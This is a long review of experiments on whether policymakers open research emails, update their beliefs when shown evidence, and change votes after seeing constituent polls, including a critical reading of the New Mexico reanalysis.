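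The 5% were actively avoiding the information, perhaps because bad news would be demoralising or acting on it would be a burden. Many more seem to have been indifferent, and sending them the information unrequested might not have helped. Eighteen months earlier, Agness and colleagues had given report cards to a random selection of districts without requiring officials to ask for them, and the chief administrators there ended up no better informed about residents' priorities than those in other districts.

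## Whether briefs and emails are opened and read

Researchers have emailed research summaries to thousands of US legislators and tracked each email to find out how often legislators' offices open such messages.

### What an open and a click record

For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed a brief about childhood adversity to most US state legislators. To track opens, they used a method common in marketing and put a transparent one-pixel image at the top of each message. When someone opened the message, the mail program downloaded the image and a database logged the download. Each legislator also had a unique link to the brief, so the researchers could record who clicked.

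Opens and clicks are both imperfect measures. Some mail programs block images, so a person can read an email without registering an open. Others download images in advance, which registers an open even if nobody has looked. An open is also registered when someone deletes the message after a second. A click is better evidence of interest, but it shows only that the brief appeared on a screen, and it misses people who learned what they needed from the email itself. Neither measure identifies the reader. Purtle and colleagues could not tell legislators from staff, so their figures describe offices.

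These errors distort the overall rates more than the comparison between two versions of an email, because blocked images should be about equally common in both groups. An email that gets more clicks can also lead to more action. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing*, a 2025 trial with clinicians, not officials, compared an email about a legal duty to use a database with one about its clinical benefits. Among recipients, 35% clicked a link in the first email and 21% in the second. The first email raised the share with an account by 17 percentage points and the second by 8.

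Legislators' offices open few of these emails. Purtle and colleagues recorded an open for 18.7% of the 6,509 legislators who received their first email and 17.7% of those who received a second one two weeks later. After the first email, only 3.2% clicked through to the brief and 16 legislators asked to consult the researcher. After the second, 2.3% clicked through and 22 asked for a consultation. In another experiment, only 11% of legislators opened a dashboard of their constituents' opinions.

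The same offices tend to open emails, which limits the benefit of sending more. According to COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?*, 46% of about 3,000 state legislators opened none of the five science emails they received in summer 2020, while 19% always opened them quickly. The rest opened only a few.

### Economic costs, local figures and party

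Purtle and colleagues tested which kinds of evidence attract legislators. Every legislator was sent a one-page brief on how abuse, neglect and similar experiences in childhood raise the risk of mental illness and addiction, with a list of state policies that might help. One group's brief gave national figures on how common these experiences are, a second group's gave figures for their own state, and a third group's gave the state figures plus an estimate of what child maltreatment costs the state's public services. The subject line and text of each email matched the version of the brief it carried.

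In the first mailing, 22.8% of the offices in the group with cost estimates opened the email, compared with 18.5% in the group with national figures and 14.9% in the group with state figures alone. The cost estimates seemed to attract only Democrats, 28.4% of whom opened the email, compared with 19.3% of Democrats in the national group. Among Republicans, the rates were 17.4% with cost estimates, 17.8% with national figures and 11.3% with state figures alone. In earlier surveys, Republican legislators had placed more value on economic evidence about these issues than Democrats had, so officials' stated preferences may not reliably predict which emails they open.

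The extra opens did not lead to more reading of the brief. Click rates were about 3% in all three groups, and requests for consultation did not differ either. The words "economic impact" in the subject line probably account for the extra opens, because recipients see that line first. Purtle and colleagues sensibly advise putting the most important evidence in the email itself, since most people who open it will not click.

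The differences between the groups are much less certain than the sample size suggests. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each group to limit spillover, but legislators in the same state behaved alike, perhaps partly because they share a mail system that either blocks tracking images or doesn't. The 6,509 legislators therefore provide only as much information as a few hundred independent ones would. Once the analysis allowed for this, the odds of opening the email with cost estimates could plausibly have been anywhere from about half to 2.7 times the odds for the email with national figures, so the experiment can't establish that cost estimates increase opening. Purtle and colleagues' test of whether the effect differed by party didn't account for the similarity within states.

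The evidence for an overall difference between the parties is stronger, because each state has legislators from both. Democrats opened the first email more often than Republicans (22.7% vs. 15.3%) and were about twice as likely to click. These differences remained after accounting for similarity among legislators from the same state, but they might still be specific to this topic or to emails from a university researcher.

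### Subject lines, senders and timing

A team at Pennsylvania State University has run many experiments on email subject lines. Scott and Pugel (2022), in *Increasing the reach of science using tailored and targeted messages*, describe four, on COVID-19, violence, exploitation and policing. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line increased engagement in three of the four. *Getting racial equity research into the hands of policymakers* (Penn State, 2021) reports that in another four trials, policymakers opened more emails when the subject line contained words such as "oppression" and "threats" than when it was neutral.

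The gains from such wording are modest. Purtle and colleagues report that in a 2020 series of experiments on how subject lines framed disparities, no version raised opening by more than 21% over another. If 20% of offices open a neutral email, a gain of that size brings the figure to about 24%. Selective publication may also have inflated the published gains, since Quorum's *science of congressional engagement* puts the number of the team's experiments at over one hundred. (Quorum sells the software that the team uses to send and track its emails.)

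The evidence on local information is mixed. Including a district's name in the subject line usually helped, but Purtle and colleagues found no benefit from state statistics. Scott and Pugel also found that how common a problem was in a legislator's state barely predicted engagement. Perhaps legislators respond to signs that a message is meant for them, regardless of the figures it contains. The best predictor of engagement was sitting on a relevant committee. For example, members of judiciary committees engaged more with emails about policing. Legislators were not randomly assigned to committees, so membership may not itself cause engagement, but senders can still use it to choose recipients.

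*Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) reports that policymakers engaged more with emails about substance-use research when the sender described their own experience of substance use. A personal story changes both the email's content and what the reader knows about the sender, so either could explain the result.

Timing has much less experimental support, although advice to researchers often stresses it. Quorum's *research backed tips for emailing legislators* explains that the Penn State team sends competing versions at the same moment so that the time of day can't affect the comparison. This isolates the effect of the subject line but doesn't test when to send an email.

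Much other advice rests on similarly thin evidence. Ashcraft, Quinn and Brownson (2020), in *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, screened 5,225 titles and abstracts and found 27 studies that evaluated how research reaches US policymakers. Only nine used any quantitative methods. The review recommends starting early, recruiting "champions" for the evidence and learning how the policy process works, but it bases this advice mainly on interviews and case studies. The advice to start early hardly needs a trial, since a brief that arrives after the vote can't affect it. How much a champion adds is still unknown, and an experiment could measure it.

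### The style of the brief and who reads it

Brownson and colleagues tested the style of briefs in 2011 by emailing state legislators, legislative staff and executive officials one of four briefs on mammography screening. Each brief was built around either data or a story, and used either state or local figures. Ashcraft and colleagues report that the 291 participants found all four styles understandable and credible. Staff were more inclined to use and share the briefs with stories, while legislators were more inclined to use and share those with data. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* notes that these results were self-reported. The experiment therefore does not establish which brief a busy office would read or use.

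A later experiment, reported in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024), compared how local officials rated four briefs on using zoning rules to reduce obesity: a conventional one, one with stories, one that presented risks in more accessible numbers and pictures, and one with both the stories and the more accessible risk information. About 42% of the officials said they were likely to use the information, and no version rated significantly higher than the others. But with only about 83 officials per brief, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 21 percentage points or more in the share likely to use it.

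Dodson and colleagues invited 7,950 officials to take a survey, and 331 finished it. The brief appeared inside the survey, so everyone who took part was shown it. Those 331 were probably more patient readers than most of their colleagues. The other 7,600 never got to the brief, so its style could not affect them. Of those who answered, 92% said that data on their own area were important in choosing what to work on. As with the Republicans and economic evidence, this is a stated preference and may not predict what they open.

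If staff and legislators prefer different briefs, it matters who is reading. Ashcraft and colleagues describe a 2002 survey in which legislators were more likely to read printed material, while staff gave higher ratings to online content. Habits have surely changed since then, but these experiments still have no record of whether a printed brief was opened. Issues in Science and Technology's *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, which draws on interviews with 30 senior congressional staff, argues that knowing whom staff trust is the most effective way to influence legislation. Interviews can't establish that, but they suggest that an email opened by an aide may still succeed if the aide passes the information on, which open and click data don't show.

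AI has made summaries much cheaper to write, but trials of AI-written summaries have mostly tested readers other than legislators and officials. In *Man vs. Machine*, Keenan, Koo and colleagues (2024) gave 366 people in eleven countries a blog post about a food policy paper. Either researchers or ChatGPT-4 had written the post, and a randomly chosen label named either humans or AI as the author. When the label named humans, readers rated the AI's posts lower than the researchers' posts, even though the AI's posts used simpler language. This difference disappeared when the label named AI. Readers' stated intentions to use the research did not differ significantly between the groups. Keenan and colleagues recruited readers through a research institute's mailing lists and social media, so this was not a sample of officials. Much stronger models have also replaced ChatGPT-4 since the study.

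Officials may also start asking AI for evidence instead of waiting for a brief. For *A Mixed-Methods Study of Policymakers' Adoption of AI*, Crowley, Wright and colleagues (2026) interviewed 45 US state legislators between August 2024 and July 2025. Eight said they used AI in their legislative work, 21 said they did not, and 16 preferred not to say. The researchers also built an AI assistant that answers questions from a database of evaluated social programmes. Users praised its speed, but the researchers did not randomly assign access, so its effect on what legislators know is still unmeasured.

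### From the inbox to public statements

Even when open rates are low, a sender who emails often enough may still reach some offices. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tested a year of emails in the SCOPE trial. They randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health-related committees to receive research summaries and 1,016 to receive none. Starting in spring 2020, researchers sent the first group and their staff up to 75 emails, one or two a week, about the pandemic and problems it affected, such as violence and drug use. Each email linked to a fact sheet of one or two pages and came from a named researcher who offered to answer questions.

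Scott and colleagues searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 phrases associated with research, such as "evidence-based". They estimated that legislators who received the emails published 24% more posts containing such phrases (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%). The absolute difference was small, with an average of 1.59 such posts per legislator over 16 months, compared with 1.36 in the comparison group.

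The result also depends on the statistical model. About 70% of the legislators had no such posts, some of them probably because they had no public account, and the model is meant to separate those without an account from the rest. A plain comparison of the two averages gives a difference of 0.23 posts with a standard error of about 0.15, which is not statistically significant. The model is a reasonable choice for data with so many zeros, but the evidence is weaker than one might assume from the 24% figure.

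The emails increased legislators' posts mentioning data or analysis by 67%, and posts using concepts from research, such as risk factors, by 28%. Posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 69%, possibly because the legislators felt that enough research already existed. The emails did not significantly change the number of posts that used research to describe the size of a problem, support a solution or discuss methods. They also did not clearly affect whether a legislator posted any research language at all. The lack of change in posts about solutions is discouraging for anyone hoping to influence policy, because those posts are the closest to a decision.

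Scott and colleagues did not report how many offices opened the emails, so the trial can't separate the effect of reading from the effect of contact with researchers. Each mailing led on average to two substantial exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify, which would be about 150 exchanges over 75 mailings among some 3,000 offices. Spillover to the comparison group may also have hidden part of the effect. The researchers counted phrases without checking what the posts claimed, so a legislator who misread a fact sheet and misquoted it would have counted as using research.

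## Whether officials revise their beliefs when shown evidence

Officials are often right to move their beliefs only part of the way towards a study's finding, so judging whether they are closed-minded requires a standard for how much the study should change their beliefs. For this standard, most researchers use Bayesian updating, a rule from probability theory for combining an existing belief with new data.

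### How far a study should move a belief

The hypothetical mayor's new estimate was a weighted average of her old one and the study's finding. Bayesian updating supplies the weight. If the uncertainty in her existing belief (her prior) and in the study both follow bell curves, the weight on the study is

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + study variance),

where each variance is the square of a standard deviation or standard error. She should move further if she was unsure to begin with or if the study is precise.

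Suppose she expects a reminder letter to bring in 1 extra household in every 100, with a standard deviation of 3. In other words, she would give about two-to-one odds that the true figure lies between −2 and 4. Researchers then send letters to 200 households, leave another 200 alone, and find a gain of 9. If about half of the households normally pay, the standard error is 5 points. The weight on the study is

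3² ÷ (3² + 5²) = 0.26,

and her estimate rises from 1 to about 3.

With ten times as many households, the study's variance would fall from 25 to 2.5 and its weight would rise to 0.78. The same finding would then bring her estimate to about 7 extra households, well above the 4 at which the letters pay for themselves. The ratio of the study's weight to the prior's weight would rise from 0.36 to 3.6. This ratio should grow in proportion to the sample size, however sure the official was beforehand, so researchers can test whether it does without measuring her certainty.

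An official can have good reason to revise her beliefs only slightly. A mayor with long experience of tax collection might start with a standard deviation of 1 point, and should then give the smaller study a weight of only 0.04. Officials might also doubt that results from one town apply to another. If the true effect of letters varies between towns with a standard deviation of 4 points, that adds 16 to the study's variance. An official whose initial standard deviation is 3 points should then give even a study of a million households a weight of no more than 9 ÷ 25, or 0.36.

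### Brazilian officials and early-childhood programmes

Hjort and colleagues measured how much Brazilian officials revised their beliefs in an experiment separate from the one on tax letters. At 14 conferences in 2017 and 2018, they recruited 764 officials from 579 municipalities during breaks between sessions. About half were mayors, and most of the others were local legislators or heads of municipal departments. Each official used a tablet to estimate privately how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The average answer was 0.42 standard deviations, about twice what an extra year of high school adds to test scores in Brazil.

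The officials could then buy the result of a randomised trial, knowing only its location and sample size: 123 in Michigan, 130 in Jamaica, 1,420 in Colombia or 4,667 across the United States. They paid in lottery tickets for a trip to the US. Each official named the highest price they would pay, the tablet drew a price at random, and the official bought the result if that price was no higher than their bid. It was best to bid honestly, because bidding too high risked overpaying and bidding too low risked missing a result they wanted. The price was zero for 80–90% of officials, so most of them saw a result regardless of their interest in research.

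Officials bid an average of 45 of 100 tickets, worth about US$36 judging by the gift cards some of them would accept in exchange. Only 1% bid nothing. They evidently had some curiosity about research, though they were spending prize tickets rather than municipal money. They bid 9% more for the larger studies but, on average, no more for studies from Colombia and Jamaica than for American ones.

After seeing a result, the officials put about one-third of the weight on the study and two-thirds on their prior belief. They gave a second study less weight than the first, as Bayesian updating predicts, since the first should already have made them more certain. Larger studies moved them more, but study size mattered less than it should have under Bayesian updating. The Colombian study was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, so the ratio of the weight on the study to the weight on the prior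 should have been 10.9 times as high, but it was only 1.8 times as high. For the larger of the two American studies, the ratio was 5.4 times as high as for the smaller one, instead of 37.9 times.

Hjort and colleagues connect this to a well-known tendency to neglect sample size. But their benchmark assumes that a study's precision depends only on its sample size. In the mayor's case, variation between towns would cut the proper increase in the ratio from tenfold to 2.2-fold. The Brazilian officials' weak response to sample size may therefore partly reflect reasonable caution about foreign results.

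About 28% of officials did not change their estimates at all, 43% moved part of the way towards the study's finding, 15% moved in the wrong direction and 13% overshot the finding. Rounding accounts for some of the unchanged estimates, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1, so a change from 0.46 to 0.54 would not have shown up. Some of these officials may also have been very sure of their prior beliefs, although nearly all officials were willing to pay for a study, which people who are already certain have little reason to do.

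Hjort and colleagues found little sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Officials with high initial estimates did not give extra weight to even higher results, and the same was true of low estimates and even lower results. If anything, officials gave such results less weight. This finding may not extend to issues on which an official's party has taken a side, because an official can overestimate an early-childhood programme without having a political stake in it.

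### Good news, certainty and scale

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports more evidence of bias. Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers from government agencies, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects, so Vivalt and Coville could calculate how much each of them should have revised their beliefs. Policymakers expected programmes to work better than researchers did, and were more certain of this, though they were less familiar with the programmes.

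Participants estimated how much cash transfers or school meals would raise school enrolment, and then saw hypothetical results. These included a result randomly set at either 2 percentage points above the participant's own estimate or 2 points below it. Participants gave the higher results about 17 percentage points more weight than the lower ones. Among those who moved neither away from the new results nor past them, the difference was only about 8 points and not statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville also report that participants paid too little attention to confidence intervals, but this was significant in only one of three analyses. The biases did not differ significantly between policymakers and the other groups, though with so few policymakers a difference would have been hard to detect.

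To see how these biases might accumulate, Vivalt and Coville simulated what a typical participant would believe after seeing six studies. The participant would estimate the effect at 4.5 percentage points, while someone with the same prior and no bias would estimate it at 4.1. The range that the participant considered 95% likely to contain the true effect would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The overconfidence may matter more than the slight overoptimism, because an official who feels sure has less reason to look at more studies.

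The Brazilian officials showed no such preference for good news. They gave it 2 points more weight than bad news, with a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to +15. Both experiments' estimates are uncertain, so chance could account for the gap between 2 points in Brazil and 17 in the other experiment.

An official can also accept a finding without valuing the programme accordingly. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, surveyed 191 US federal employees whose work involves evidence about programmes. Each read descriptions of hypothetical programmes and chose the most they would spend on each from their department's budget. The researchers randomly varied how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether the measured outcome was the final goal or only a step towards it.

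A 1% increase in a programme's impact raised the employees' valuation of it by about 0.33% (an elasticity of 0.33). At that rate, employees would value a programme that does ten times as much good only about twice as much, and one that does a thousand times as much good about ten times as much.

Some of this insensitivity could reflect the employees' real preferences, since launching a programme may help an official's career however many people it reaches. But Toma and Bell raised the elasticity to 0.53 by showing the annual cost per person helped, which the employees could have worked out from the description. Presenting two versions of a programme side by side raised it to 0.59. Part of the problem was therefore that employees found it hard to combine several numbers into one judgement. Some employees may also have responded to the cost figure because they thought the researchers considered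 it important.

The form of the evidence mattered in other experiments too. In a follow-up, Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. Nellis and colleagues tested whether several trials together persuade people more than one does. They showed presentations in random order to 55 policy practitioners at an event in Washington, only 21% of whom were government employees. The presentations were about whether telling voters about politicians' performance changes how they vote. A set of coordinated trials had found little or no effect, while an earlier Brazilian study had found a large one. People who heard a combined analysis of five trials allocated 17% less of a hypothetical $1 million budget to voter information than people who heard the Brazilian study. Hearing about a single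 trial had no significant effect compared with hearing a presentation without results, but each comparison included fewer than 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### When evidence challenges political views

Motivated reasoning (judging evidence by whether it suits one's prior views or loyalties instead of by its quality) should be strongest on divisive issues. Cash transfers and early-childhood programmes do not divide officials the way privatisation or the minimum wage does.

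Banuri, Dercon and Gauri's *Biased Policy Professionals* tested for bias among staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. According to the World Bank, everyone saw the same data, but some judged whether a skin cream treated a rash and others whether minimum wage laws reduced poverty. The International Growth Centre's *Focusing behavioural economics on development professionals* reports that staff interpreted the skin-cream data clearly but were much less accurate about the minimum wage.

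An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose poverty fell in 60 of 100 places that raised the minimum wage and in 30 of 40 places that did not. The first group has more places where poverty fell, but a lower rate, 60% compared with 75%. A supporter of minimum wages may stop at the count because it gives a welcome answer, while an opponent may go on to work out the percentages. If the same numbers were about a skin cream, neither would have a reason to stop at the count.

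Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, found a similar pattern in survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians compared the performance of service providers. When they knew which provider was public and which was private, they interpreted the figures less accurately if these contradicted their views on privatisation. More evidence strengthened the influence of these views, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

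These results are hard to explain as reasonable caution. The politicians were asked what the table showed, and the answer does not depend on whether the table is right about schools in general. Bayesian updating allows a politician who is convinced that public schools are better some doubt about a table that favours private ones, but that doubt is no reason to misread the table.

Nathan Lee reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021). He gave US state and local policymakers expert findings on needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified organisms and rent control, some awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. Policymakers of both parties moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their side.

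A later experiment had similar results. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes how Bergan, Amakoh and colleagues showed 232 elected local officials in the US either strong evidence (multiple studies with large samples) or weak evidence (single small studies or anecdotes) on policies such as rent control, cash assistance and stand-your-ground laws. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it. Ideology affected how officials rated the evidence on two of the four policies. Conservatives, for example, found even strong evidence on cash assistance less persuasive.

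### Why the experiments disagree

The studies may disagree because they gave people different tasks. Banuri and colleagues, like Baekgaard and colleagues, gave people figures and left them to work out the conclusion, so anyone who disliked the conclusion had plenty of opportunity to misread the figures. Lee's policymakers received the experts' conclusion, which they could reject but could hardly mistake for its opposite. The issue alone cannot explain the disagreement, since needle exchanges and rent control are at least as divisive as the choice between public and private schools.

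This may also explain why more evidence helped in one experiment and not in another. Baekgaard and colleagues gave politicians more information to interpret, and so more chances to pick out the parts they liked. Bergan and colleagues improved the quality of the evidence and presented it as a message in support of a policy. Anyone trying to persuade a sceptical official should probably state the finding in words as well as supply the table. But no experiment described here compared the two formats on the same issue, so this is a guess.

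The researchers also measured different things. Suppose Democrats rate a policy 5 on a seven-point scale and Republicans rate it 3. After reading evidence in its favour, Democrats move to 6 and Republicans to 3.5. Both parties have moved towards the evidence, as in Lee's experiment, but Republicans moved only half as far, perhaps because they looked harder for flaws. Lee's results count against the idea that officials ignore unwelcome evidence or move further from the position it supports. The results are still compatible with unwelcome evidence persuading officials less than welcome evidence does.

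Even if the parties had revised their beliefs by different amounts, that would not prove bias, because Republicans might have been surer of their prior beliefs or had good reason to distrust the source. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to measure how certain officials are about a divisive issue, as Vivalt and Coville did for development programmes, and then randomly vary which side evidence of the same quality favours.

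Officials in most of these experiments also answered alone, whereas many real decisions follow a discussion. In a further experiment, Banuri and colleagues had policy professionals discuss the problems and found that deliberation may reduce some of the biases. A colleague with the opposite view has an incentive to point out the comparison that a motivated reader skipped. That safeguard would be weaker in a party meeting where everyone shares the same view.

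### Policy briefs and readers without an opinion

Much of the evidence officials receive concerns subjects on which they have no firm view. Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012), in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, studied how a brief affects such readers. They invited more than 75,000 people on development mailing lists to take part, and 807 did. The Institute of Development Studies' *Exploring the impact of research communications* describes the participants as highly educated and mostly employed by government and non-government institutions, so not all of them were officials.

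The brief summarised research on whether farming programmes, such as those that breed more nutritious crops (biofortification) or encourage home gardens, improve children's nutrition. It reported that these programmes increased consumption of the foods they promoted, but that there was no evidence that they affected children's nutritional status, and that the studies were few and often weak. In the experiment described in the World Economic Forum's *Do policy briefs change beliefs?*, participants randomly received the brief alone, the brief with an opinion piece credited to the director of a development organisation, the brief with the same piece credited to a research fellow, or an unrelated brief.

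The brief made people more likely to have an opinion about the strength of the evidence. On biofortification, it also led readers to rate the evidence slightly lower, a change that came from people who had expressed no opinion beforehand. The three versions had similar effects, so the director's name did not make the brief detectably more persuasive. In *What is the impact of a policy brief?*, Masset, Gaarder and colleagues (2013) analyse the same experiment and find no evidence that the brief changed existing beliefs.

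Bayesian updating would predict much of this. Even weak evidence should carry a lot of weight with a reader who has no opinion, because that reader's prior is very uncertain. A reader who already knows the subject should move less, especially when the brief describes the underlying studies as weak. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a brief with strong findings. About half of the participants had dropped out by the first follow-up and 70% by the last, three months later. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it is less likely to have biased the comparison, but the smaller sample made a change harder to detect.

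The experiment is even less informative about what readers did afterwards, because Beynon and colleagues relied on readers' own reports of their intentions and actions. The Institute of Development Studies adds that the agricultural review was not easy to act on. A reader who learns that nobody yet knows whether home gardens improve children's nutrition might sensibly do nothing, or wait for a better study.

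### From survey answers to decisions

In Brazil, officials answered within minutes of seeing the study, so they may have repeated something close to its figure without changing their minds. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, asked US state and local education officials to predict how charter schools in an urban district would affect maths scores, showed some of them researchers' estimates, and asked again six weeks later. Those shown the estimates still gave the research nearly 20% of the weight in their beliefs. The effect was large and lasting only among those who had also received a short, accessible explanation of how the researchers had reached their estimate, so a figure alone may change survey answers without having much lasting effect on beliefs.

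Officials may not act on a new belief even if it lasts. Like the mayor's estimate of what the letters bring in, an official's support has to pass a threshold before she acts, and an average rise of one point on a seven-point scale does not show how many officials passed it. Surveys also leave out the difficulties of acting on a new belief. Participants in Toma and Bell's experiment did not have to cut another programme to pay for the one they favoured, and the legislators in Lee's did not have to explain a vote to party leaders.

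Researchers can reduce this gap by attaching consequences to the answers. Hjort and colleagues offered their officials practical advice on setting up an early-childhood programme, again in exchange for lottery tickets. Officials whom the research had made more optimistic were willing to give up more tickets for the advice. This is better evidence of interest than a stated intention, but it doesn't show that they would set up a programme. Vivalt and Coville had participants divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one participant's choice, drawn at random. Participants who saw results 1 percentage point higher gave 7.1 percentage points more of the money to cash transfers. With money at stake, participants did take uncertainty into account, and those who saw wider confidence intervals gave 8.4 points less to cash transfers and 5.7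 points more to research.

The money came from a small external fund, so the participants did not have to answer to voters or a finance ministry for how they spent it. They had also come to workshops on impact evaluation or worked at development banks, and were probably more receptive to research than most officials. In Toma and Bell's experiment, only 13% of the federal employees invited completed the survey. Those who ignored the invitation may also ignore research they receive at work.

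Survey experiments can also err in the other direction. Officials may give a hypothetical programme a few seconds' thought but study a real one for weeks, with staff to explain the figures. In their separate experiment with tax letters, Hjort and colleagues found that the beliefs of both mayors and tax officials still differed 15 to 24 months after the session, and that more towns had adopted the letters. But they had not measured the mayors' beliefs beforehand, so they could not calculate how much any individual mayor's beliefs had changed.

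## Constituent opinion and legislators' votes

Many US legislators misjudge what their districts want, so an accurate poll should change some of their votes if they want to follow their voters. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) report a test of this in New Mexico during a special legislative session on the governor's spending proposals in the summer of 2008. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals, calculated the results for each district, and sent these results to a randomly selected half of the legislature. They then compared how the two halves voted.

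The legislators who received their district's results were much more likely to vote in line with constituents' opinion. Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to be more responsive than they normally are, and can be when they have solid information about their constituents. The experiment measured actual votes on spending, so it comes much closer to measuring decisions than the survey experiments do. However, the precision of its estimated effect on votes depends on the number of legislators, which is much smaller than the number of residents surveyed.

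### Why the effect should depend on the poll

A poll should change only the votes of legislators who would otherwise vote against their district's opinion without knowing it. It should therefore make some legislators more likely to support a bill, make others less likely to, and have no effect on many.

Suppose that, without seeing a poll, 80% of legislators would vote for a spending bill, whatever their district thinks. Half of the districts favour the bill and half oppose it. Seeing a poll then changes the votes of half of the legislators who would otherwise have voted against their district's opinion.

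| District opinion | Yes votes without a poll | Yes votes with a poll | Change in yes votes | Change in votes that match the district |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly in favour | 80% | 90% | +10 points | +10 points |
| Mostly against | 80% | 40% | −40 points | +40 points |
| All districts | 80% | 65% | −15 points | +25 points |

The polls reduced overall support for the bill, even though half of them were favourable, because the bill was already popular in the chamber and few opponents were left to persuade. Researchers who counted only yes votes would report a 15-point fall, so they need to analyse districts with high and low support separately, or count how many votes match district opinion.

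Analyzing more and less supportive districts separately leaves few legislators in each comparison. New Mexico's House has 70 members. If researchers sent polls to 35 of them and the votes were otherwise evenly split, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 percentage points. Among the 35 members with the least supportive districts, it would be about 17 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 47 points or more.

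The polls themselves were also imprecise. A survey of 10,690 people works out at about 153 for each of the 70 House districts. The 95% margin of error for a sample of that size is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 153) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

A legislator could be confident that most of the district was in favour if the poll showed 70% support, but not if it showed 54%. Legislators who read the polls carefully would therefore respond mainly to lopsided results, so the experiment could have changed fewer votes.

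### The spillover reanalysis and its correction

Butler and Nickerson assumed that legislators who received no poll were unaffected by the polls their colleagues received. In 2014, Coppock reanalysed the experiment without this assumption. In his main model, information spread between legislators with similar ideologies, so a legislator was more exposed if many like-minded colleagues had received polls.

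The analyst first guesses two numbers, the direct effect of receiving a poll and the indirect effect of exposure through colleagues, and uses them to calculate how each legislator would have voted if nobody had received a poll. If the guess is right, any relationship between these calculated votes and the lottery should be due to chance. The analyst repeats this for a grid of possible pairs. The pair that fits best becomes the estimate, and the pairs that are consistent with the data form the confidence intervals.

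Coppock's best estimates in 2014 were that the information made legislators less likely to vote for the bill, with a direct effect of 30 percentage points and an indirect effect of 22.5 points. He concluded that the total effect was nearly twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported, because their comparison group had also been partly exposed to the polls.

Because of a coding error, the table of ideological similarity between legislators listed every pair as equally close, so the model in effect did not account for ideology. Three other researchers noticed the error when they tried to replicate the result, and Coppock published a correction.

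| | Original estimate (95% interval) | Corrected estimate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect | −0.30 (−0.575 to 0.000) | −0.25 (−0.625 to 0.175) |
| Indirect effect | −0.225 (−0.325 to −0.025) | −0.15 (−0.325 to 0.200) |

The correction changed the estimates only slightly but made the intervals much wider. For a group of 35 legislators, half of the New Mexico House, the corrected interval for the direct effect runs from a loss of about 22 votes to a gain of about 6. Coppock withdrew the claim that indirect exposure had changed votes and wrote that the experiment was too small to detect spillover.

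The correction removes the claim that the true effect was twice as large, but it does not overturn Butler and Nickerson's result. Coppock's model estimates two effects from the same few votes, so its estimates are less certain than a simple comparison of two groups. The corrected figure of −0.25 also describes votes for the bill across all districts, whereas Butler and Nickerson's claim was about votes that matched opinion in the district. As the invented example shows, the two can differ considerably.

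Still, the original comparison depends on the assumption that legislators did not share the polls with each other. That assumption is doubtful in a special session, when members are together in one building and working on the same few proposals. Without it, the results are consistent with the polls having had no effect. The New Mexico experiment is therefore suggestive evidence that polls can change votes, but it covers only one small legislature in one unusual session. That is not enough to support a claim about legislators in general, let alone to estimate how large the effect is.

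### A dashboard that few legislators opened

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, reported much less encouraging results from two later experiments. They invited 2,346 sitting US legislators to visit an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, based on the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large national survey. Despite extensive efforts to reach the legislators, only 11% opened the dashboard in the first study and 2.3% in the second. Those who opened it were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions.

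With so few visitors, the dashboard could hardly have made legislators as a whole better informed. If it had cut each visitor's average error from 20 percentage points to 10, the average error across everyone invited would have fallen by 1.1 points in the first study and about 0.2 in the second.

Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. The low opening rates are weak evidence for this, because legislators ignore most unsolicited email, and leaving a message unopened is not the same as rejecting the facts in it. Only 3.2% of offices clicked through to Purtle and colleagues' brief on childhood adversity after the first email, so the 11% who opened the dashboard is, if anything, rather high.

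The lack of improvement among visitors is more troubling, because these legislators had shown some interest. But only about 260 of the 2,346 legislators (11%) visited, and researchers can measure accuracy only for those who also answer questions about public opinion, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Some visitors may also have glanced at one issue and left, or had an aide look for them. The result rules out a dashboard as a simple cure for the misperceptions that Broockman and Skovron documented, but legislators who study a poll of their district may still learn from it.

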